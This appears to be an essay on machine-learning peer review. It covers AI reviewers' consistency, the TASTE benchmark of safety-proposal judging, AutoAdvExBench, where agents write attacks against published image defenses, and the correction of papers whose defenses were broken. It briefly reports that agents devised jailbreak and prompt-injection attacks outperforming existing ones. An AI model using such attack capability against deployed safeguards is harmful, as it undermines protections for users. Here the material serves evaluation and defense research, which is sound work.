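An agreement of 61% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34, almost the same as the 0.33 between reviewers' final scores at ICLR 2025.

When AI judges compared two hypotheses directly, they matched the scientists' preferences 53% to 61% of the time, which looks nearly as good. But they sometimes changed their answer when the researchers rephrased the question in a logically equivalent way. A model that Bao and colleagues trained on scientists' ratings did better, reaching 69% for novelty in biology. All these tests used hypotheses from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, so AI judges might do better or worse on machine learning papers that include results.

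A conference could make an AI reviewer more consistent than any human committee, for example by keeping its instructions constant and averaging many runs. This would make its reviews more reliable, but not necessarily more valid.

Averaging helps only with errors that vary from run to run. Suppose a model overlooks a missing adaptive attack in 60% of the papers that need one (an invented figure). If the runs were independent, five runs would all overlook it in only $0.6^5$, or about 8%, of those papers. If the model overlooks it in the same papers every time, all five runs still miss it in 60% of those papers, and their agreement would look like strong evidence.

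Reviews submitted by different people may not be independent if those people used AI. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that AI reviewers lack human reviewers' diversity of perspectives. If the AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 were spread at random, about one paper in five had at least two of them. An area chair might treat praise for the same experiment in two such reviews as independent confirmation, even though both opinions could have come from the same model.

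### Judging proposals for safety research

AI companies hope to automate part of their safety research, which would require models that can tell a promising project from a poor one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could identify which proposal experienced safety researchers had preferred in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the proposals. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. These should be the easy cases, but Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice only 77% of the time. Before the discussion and filtering, agreement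 was 53%, barely better than chance. Some of the early disagreement had mundane causes, such as one person misreading a proposal.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so even this result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

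TASTE has too few pairs to rank the models reliably, but its results give no reason to trust any of them to choose between safety projects. When the researchers posted *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark also measures only agreement with experts. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked, so a model that disagreed with the experts might sometimes have been right.

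An AI model can test a robustness claim by attacking the defense instead of giving an opinion about it, and anyone can measure the result.

### Giving an AI the code

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can break published image defenses. An agent receives the paper, or another description of the defense, together with working code, and has to write a program that produces adversarial examples. Another program then measures the defended model's accuracy on those examples, and the agent gets no credit for a convincing explanation of why the defense should fail.

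The researchers searched nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted on arXiv over ten years and found 211 that proposed reasonably different image defenses and had public code. They could get the code to run for only 46 of these papers, and most of the rest still failed after a few hours of work. Common causes were outdated software and missing instructions, so these failures don't mean the results were wrong. The 46 papers provided 51 working defenses, since some papers propose several or have more than one version of the code. The researchers added 24 exercises from a Google course, which reimplement real defenses as simply as possible.

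The version published at ICML 2025 reports how many defenses the agents broke:

| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many of the real defenses. Research code is often messy and poorly documented, so an agent has to work out how the code functions before attacking it. Carlini and colleagues conclude that a good score on exercises poorly predicts how an agent will do on real code.

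The 37% figure may overstate or understate the agents' skill. Other researchers had already published attacks on some of the defenses, and a model might have learned these during training, although giving an earlier agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate. Some of the defenses may also be sound. The collection includes versions of adversarial training, which has largely held up, so even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%. The researchers also caution that breaking a defense in their collection does not prove that its best version fails, because they may have used a simplified version or poor settings.

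These agents are also out of date, and current ones would probably break more defenses. For language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attack methods that outperformed more than 30 existing ones at jailbreaking and prompt injection. It argues that every evaluation of a defense should include at least this kind of automated testing.

### A verdict and a counterexample

Suppose an AI reviewer gives the paper on the image classifier a low score and flags its robustness claim as doubtful. To decide whether to believe the review, the area chair would need to know how often the model is right about papers like this one. If an agent instead supplies 500 altered pictures, a short program can check that no color value moved by more than 8 and that the defended classifier gets every picture wrong. If both are true, the area chair doesn't need to trust the agent or know whether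 it understood the paper or copied an old attack.

The check has to run on the authors' own model, in case the agent changed the defense while working on it. People make similar mistakes. For example, the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" altered the images too much.

Some comments in an AI review are almost as easy to check as an attack. GPT-4 identified the flaws in Sabre when given the 2019 checklist and told where to look. A person can confirm in a minute, for example, the comment that a classifier cannot be 60% accurate on identical grey squares. Knowing where to look is a large part of reviewing, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4 would have caught the problem as an ordinary reviewer. But a conference can use such a comment without trusting the model's overall score.

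Other safety claims can't be checked so simply, for example that a chatbot refuses harmful requests or that a company's models have no severe hidden misalignment.

An attack that fails is also much less informative than one that succeeds. Let $p$ be the probability that a defense is flawed before the test, and $d$ the share of flawed defenses that the agent can break. If the agent never breaks a sound defense, the probability that a defense is flawed after surviving the test is

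$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

If 70% of defenses are flawed and the agent can break 40% of those, a defense that survives still has a 58% chance of being flawed. With an agent that breaks 90% of flawed defenses, the chance falls to 19%. Both figures hold only if the authors did not have the same agent. Authors who had it could keep adjusting their defense until the agent could no longer break it, and the defense might pass the conference's test without being any safer against a different attacker.

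## Correcting the record and changing the review

When researchers break an accepted defense, the paper usually stays in the conference's proceedings unchanged, with the original robustness figure and no link to the attack. Conferences could correct such papers after acceptance, or change the review so that fewer false claims get through.

### Why conferences rarely correct papers

A journal's editors stay in place after a paper appears and can retract it even if its authors object, whereas a conference committee disperses after the meeting. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the largest machine learning conferences have no editorial board that could remove a flawed paper and no procedure for attaching a correction. Only the authors can withdraw an accepted paper, and in machine learning they rarely do, even after admitting a mistake.

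PMLR, which publishes ICML's proceedings, keeps its web pages on GitHub, where anyone can propose a fix for a typo. According to PMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a change to the paper itself needs permission from the volume's editor. The FAQ does not cover what to do if a reader can show that a paper's main result is false.

Other parts of computer science have formal rules for correcting papers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many computing conferences, has a *Policy on the Withdrawal, Correction, Retraction, and Removal of Works* (2018) that requires clear notice of every change and the reason for it. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) covers 46,087 retractions at publishers including ACM and IEEE, which publishes the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Even a small conference can put someone in charge of corrections. EDM's *Proceedings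 Curator* describes such a role at a conference on educational data mining, but the curator corrects only minor errors that leave a paper's conclusions intact.

Retraction would be too severe for many broken defenses. If a paper reports 54% accuracy against the attacks it lists and a later attack reduces this to 3%, the original measurement may have been correct. Sabre is different, because a mistake in the evaluation code produced the published figures. Publishers do retract papers for mistakes. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes a set of about 12,700 retracted papers, and 27% of the retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results. In either case, a short note giving the lower figure and a link to the attack would help readers.

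### Where critiques go instead

Someone who breaks a defense can submit a new paper about it, and conferences have accepted several such papers. But reviewers may not care about the earlier paper, and a few have ties to its authors. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a critic who chose the journal TMLR because it invites reproducibility studies, but still had to argue hard with indifferent reviewers.

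ICLR lets the public comment on submissions during review, but few people see the comments and the committee can ignore them. Schaeffer says he used one to show that an ICLR 2025 submission had suppressed contrary evidence. By his account, the area chair rejected the paper but was overruled, and ICLR made it a spotlight.

Other critiques appear only on blogs or social media. One researcher found that a paper on a new training method had compared it with a badly tuned competing method. He posted this on Twitter but didn't write a paper about it because he thought the field would not value one. Informal critiques can be right, as Carlini's account of Sabre was, but the original authors can dismiss them as unreviewed while their own paper remains accepted.

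Even a reviewed critique can get little attention. The online journal *Distill* published a reply to a well-known paper on why adversarial examples exist, and the reply has 2% as many citations as the original. This suggests that most people who come across the original never see the reply. It doesn't show how many readers were misled, since many papers that cite the original may not depend on the disputed part.

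Errors can also spread into later work. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a formula for how much a language model's output changes when it writes several answers and keeps the best one. Other researchers used the formula to study what happens when a model is optimized too hard for an imperfect measure of quality. The formula turned out to give only an upper bound, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of no one who has rechecked the original results.

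### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to open a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with its own reviewing standards and a link from each critique to the paper it criticizes. They published the proposal in NeurIPS's position paper track. They compare their idea to NeurIPS's datasets and benchmarks track, which the conference created after deciding that researchers had too little incentive to do that work.

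They preferred "refutations" to "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still misleading. Anyone who repeats the tests in the image classifier paper with the same attacks will get 54% again. A refutation also requires a definite claim. Carlini complained in 2020 that the researchers behind InstaHide, a privacy method, called it private without defining the term, so nobody could claim to have broken it.

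The proposed track would exclude papers that only dispute credit or criticize minor details, and reviewers would consider how influential the criticized work is. The original authors would take part in the review, because critiques can also be wrong, as the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" was.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the proposal is mostly anecdotal. They don't estimate how many accepted papers need refuting or how many sound critiques conferences reject. Several of them also wrote critiques that the paper uses as examples, so they are not neutral.

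No major machine learning conference seems to have adopted the track under that name in 2026. The closest equivalent is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began at ICLR in 2018. It is now an official track of NeurIPS 2026, which opens in Sydney on 6 December. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* welcomes careful failures to reproduce a result as much as confirmations. TMLR must first accept a paper, and the organizers then check mainly that it suits the track.

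NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* gives critics a larger audience but little power to correct the record. Accepted papers do not join the NeurIPS proceedings, and the call does not mention linking the original paper to the critique. Submissions must concern work published since 2025, which rules out critiques of Sabre. But the track accepts tests of whether a claim holds in new settings, so a successful attack on a recent defense could probably qualify.

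### Whether papers still cite broken defenses as working

Nobody seems to have counted how often later papers treat a broken defense as if it worked. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that many defenses were built on earlier work that had turned out to be completely broken, but they gave no number.

Retracted papers offer a rough comparison. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* examined a random sample of 400 papers, across all fields, that had been retracted at least two years earlier. Of these, 212 (53%) were cited in work published a year or more after the retraction. The typical paper had only one such citation, and a single paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210. Some of the citing works may have mentioned the retraction.

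Broken defenses could fare worse, since they usually carry no notice. But researchers have good reasons to cite them, such as describing the attack that broke them, so a citation count alone would be misleading. Researchers could instead take a group of broken defenses, read the sentences that mention them in later papers, and count how many repeat the original figure as valid.

### Testing reforms on one defense

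One way to judge a reform is to ask whether it would have stopped a known false claim. The defense by Sarkar and colleagues is a good test case. Its reported 60.15% accuracy under attack collapsed when Zimmermann and colleagues ran a longer attack and froze the layers that a bug had left changing. Readers could have noticed from the paper that the original attack took only 20 steps, but they would have needed the code to find the unfrozen layers.

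NeurIPS requires authors to include a checklist with each submission. This can catch things that authors know they left out, but Sarkar and colleagues presumably believed that their attack worked. They could have answered every question honestly and still reported 60.15%. A checklist that required a score on the binarization test would do better, because Sarkar and colleagues would have had to explain their score of 0.04. Zimmermann and colleagues caution that some unusual designs need their own version of the test.

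Security conferences offer artifact evaluation, in which a separate committee checks that a paper's code runs. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined 744 machine learning papers from four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. It found no code for 60% of the papers, and 56% of the code it found would not run, even after up to an hour of fixing. So about 18% of the papers had working code. The study took an estimated eight person-years.

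Papers were not significantly more likely to come with code after USENIX Security set up the first of these committees in 2020. Evaluated code did run more often than other code, but authors volunteer for evaluation, and those with tidy code may be more willing to do so. According to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), most venues evaluate code only after accepting the paper, so the evaluation can't affect the decision.

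Artifact evaluation might have made the defense by Sarkar and colleagues seem more credible. A volunteer who ran their code would probably have got about 60% and could have awarded a badge for reproduced results. Olszewski and colleagues warn that rerunning bad code repeats its errors. Access to the code still matters, because Zimmermann and colleagues found the bug by examining it. But Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defenses they broke, so available code is not necessarily tested before acceptance.

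Attacking a defense also requires adapting its code, which is harder than running it. ISI's *Even verified cybersecurity research artifacts can be hard to reuse* describes a study of 97 artifacts that had earned one of the highest badges at two security conferences. The researchers warn that a badge does not guarantee that others can still install or adapt the code months or years later.

A conference could instead require an adaptive attack. Most of the thirteen papers Tramèr and colleagues examined already included one, so the requirement alone would achieve little. If Sarkar and colleagues had added a new attack to the same faulty code, the layers would have kept changing and the new attack might have failed too.

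Someone else running a standard attack would probably have exposed the defense, because ordinary gradient steps were enough to break it once the layers were frozen. A defense by Mustafa and colleagues, another of the thirteen that Zimmermann and colleagues studied, was 32.32% accurate under its original attack. Two attacks from the AutoAttack collection reduced this to 8.16% and 0.71%. A conference could have researchers who submit image defenses upload their models to a server that runs AutoAttack. This would catch many bugs in the researchers' own tests, though it would still overstate the robustness of defenses like k-Winners Take All.

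Open challenges bring in outsiders. The contest that Nasr and colleagues ran against language-model defenses was very effective, but few conferences could find $20,000 and 500 participants for every batch of papers. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* is a cheaper challenge that asks people to have coding agents reproduce the major claims of every paper at that conference. An agent that only ran the code by Sarkar and colleagues would repeat their mistake, but one that rebuilt the evaluation from the paper might freeze the layers, as is normal practice, and get a far lower figure.

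A journal without deadlines, such as TMLR, gives reviewers time to run code, and its authors can still present their work at a conference. NeurIPS is presenting 88 journal papers this year, 64 of them from TMLR. The extra time helps only if reviewers use it for testing, and the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues counted were at least as common in TMLR as at the conferences.

A specialist reviewer might have doubted that a 20-step attack was enough and asked for a longer one, but would still have needed the code to see the main problem. Qualified reviewers are also becoming scarcer relative to submissions. According to ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026), submissions rose 62%, from 10,518 in January to 17,087 in May, while the number of reviewers rose only 23%. A conference with few people who can break defenses could assign one to each paper that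 claims robustness and leave the rest of the reviewing to others.

### Limits on who submits and who reviews

Conferences have concentrated on reducing the reviewing load. For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 papers, of which at most one can lack an author who qualifies as a reviewer. If an author exceeds either limit, ICLR rejects the excess papers at random.

According to ICLR, about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. The chairs rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee. The limit of 20 per author matters less, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. ICLR concedes that its rules may tempt qualified reviewers to put their names on papers they did not work on.

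Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) simulated the one-paper rule in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*. The rule blocked 3.6% of papers and saved about 4% of the reviewing hours. The simulation may understate the benefit, because its blocked papers are about as good as the others, while the papers blocked in practice would probably be weaker, judging by ICLR's acceptance rates.

ICLR and ICML also require many authors to review. This adds reviewers as submissions grow, but it selects them because they have published, whether or not they have ever attacked a model. Neither the caps nor compulsory reviewing would have exposed the defense by Sarkar and colleagues, since its reviewers would have read the same paper.

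### Sorting papers in stages

Arbuzov and colleagues propose a different procedure. For every 1,000 submissions, it works like this:

1. An AI system reads each paper, checks that it is clearly written and free of basic errors of reasoning, and turns back 200. A conference can leave this step out.
2. The AI system drafts a short summary of each remaining paper, covering the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence offered. The authors correct it.
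3. Each submission supplies one author as a reader. Readers put sets of ten summaries in order from best to worst, which takes about an hour per set. Twenty different readers rank each paper.
4. The top 300 papers each get three full reviews, which check whether the paper delivers what its summary claims. The conference accepts 245 of them.

The sorting takes 1,600 hours, and the full reviews, at two hours each, take 1,800. Giving all 1,000 papers three full reviews would take 6,000 hours, so the new procedure takes 57% as much time. Including the half hour that authors spend correcting each summary would raise the figure to roughly 63%. The 700 papers that never reach the last stage would get no written review.

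Arbuzov and colleagues later simulated the procedure with reviewers as inconsistent as those at ICLR 2027. When the simulated conference accepts a quarter of its papers, the procedure selects 76% of the papers that belong in the top quarter. Giving each paper three full reviews selects 57%, or 53% with ICLR's four-level scale and actual number of reviews.

The largest assumption is that an author sorting summaries judges papers about as well as a reviewer who reads them in full. Nobody has measured this, but the procedure can tolerate some error. In the original simulation, which used NeurIPS data, the current process accepted 74% of papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%. The new procedure accepted 95.5% of them, or 85.8% when each place in a sort was three times as noisy as a full review.

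The ALMA observatory uses this kind of sorting. Astronomers who apply for telescope time there rank one another's proposals in sets of ten. Across more than 8,000 proposals, their rankings varied about as much as expert panelists' independent scores. But a proposal describes planned work, so its readers don't have to judge whether a reported result is true.

### Why better sorting would not catch a false claim

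In the model by Arbuzov and colleagues, anything that impresses every reader counts as quality, including a false robustness figure. To separate the two, write the average of $n$ judgments as

$$\bar{x}=s+b+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i$$

where $s$ is what readers would think of the paper if its figures were correct, $b$ is the boost it gets from the false figure, and $e_i$ is each reader's individual error. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate the variance of $e_i$ at 2.45, taking the variance of quality as 1. Averaging three reviews reduces this to 0.82, and averaging twenty sorts reduces it to 0.12. Neither reduces $b$.

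Suppose a paper of average quality competes for a place in the top 24.5%, and a false figure raises every reader's opinion by one standard deviation (an invented amount). Its chances are then:

| | Three full reviews | Twenty sorts |
|---|---|---|
| Without the false figure | 15% | 2% |
| With the false figure | 53% | 78% |

The twenty sorts almost always exclude the paper when its figures are correct. But the false figure helps the paper more reliably in the twenty sorts than in three reviews, because random disagreement no longer interferes.

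Arbuzov and colleagues found something similar when they simulated papers with attractive presentation. Under today's process, committees agreed with each other more but accepted fewer of the papers that deserved acceptance. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that a fixed format would remove polish from the summaries. A false result would remain, because the format requires the claimed result. A summary of the paper by Sarkar and colleagues, for example, would have included the 60.15%.

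The full reviews in the last stage could still catch the mistake. But the simulation does not include that check, which would depend on three people reading the paper, much as it does now. The procedure's main benefit for safety claims may be the time it frees, about 80,000 hours for a conference the size of NeurIPS 2026. If 500 submissions (an invented number) proposed defenses, spending ten hours running the code for each would take 5,000 of those hours.
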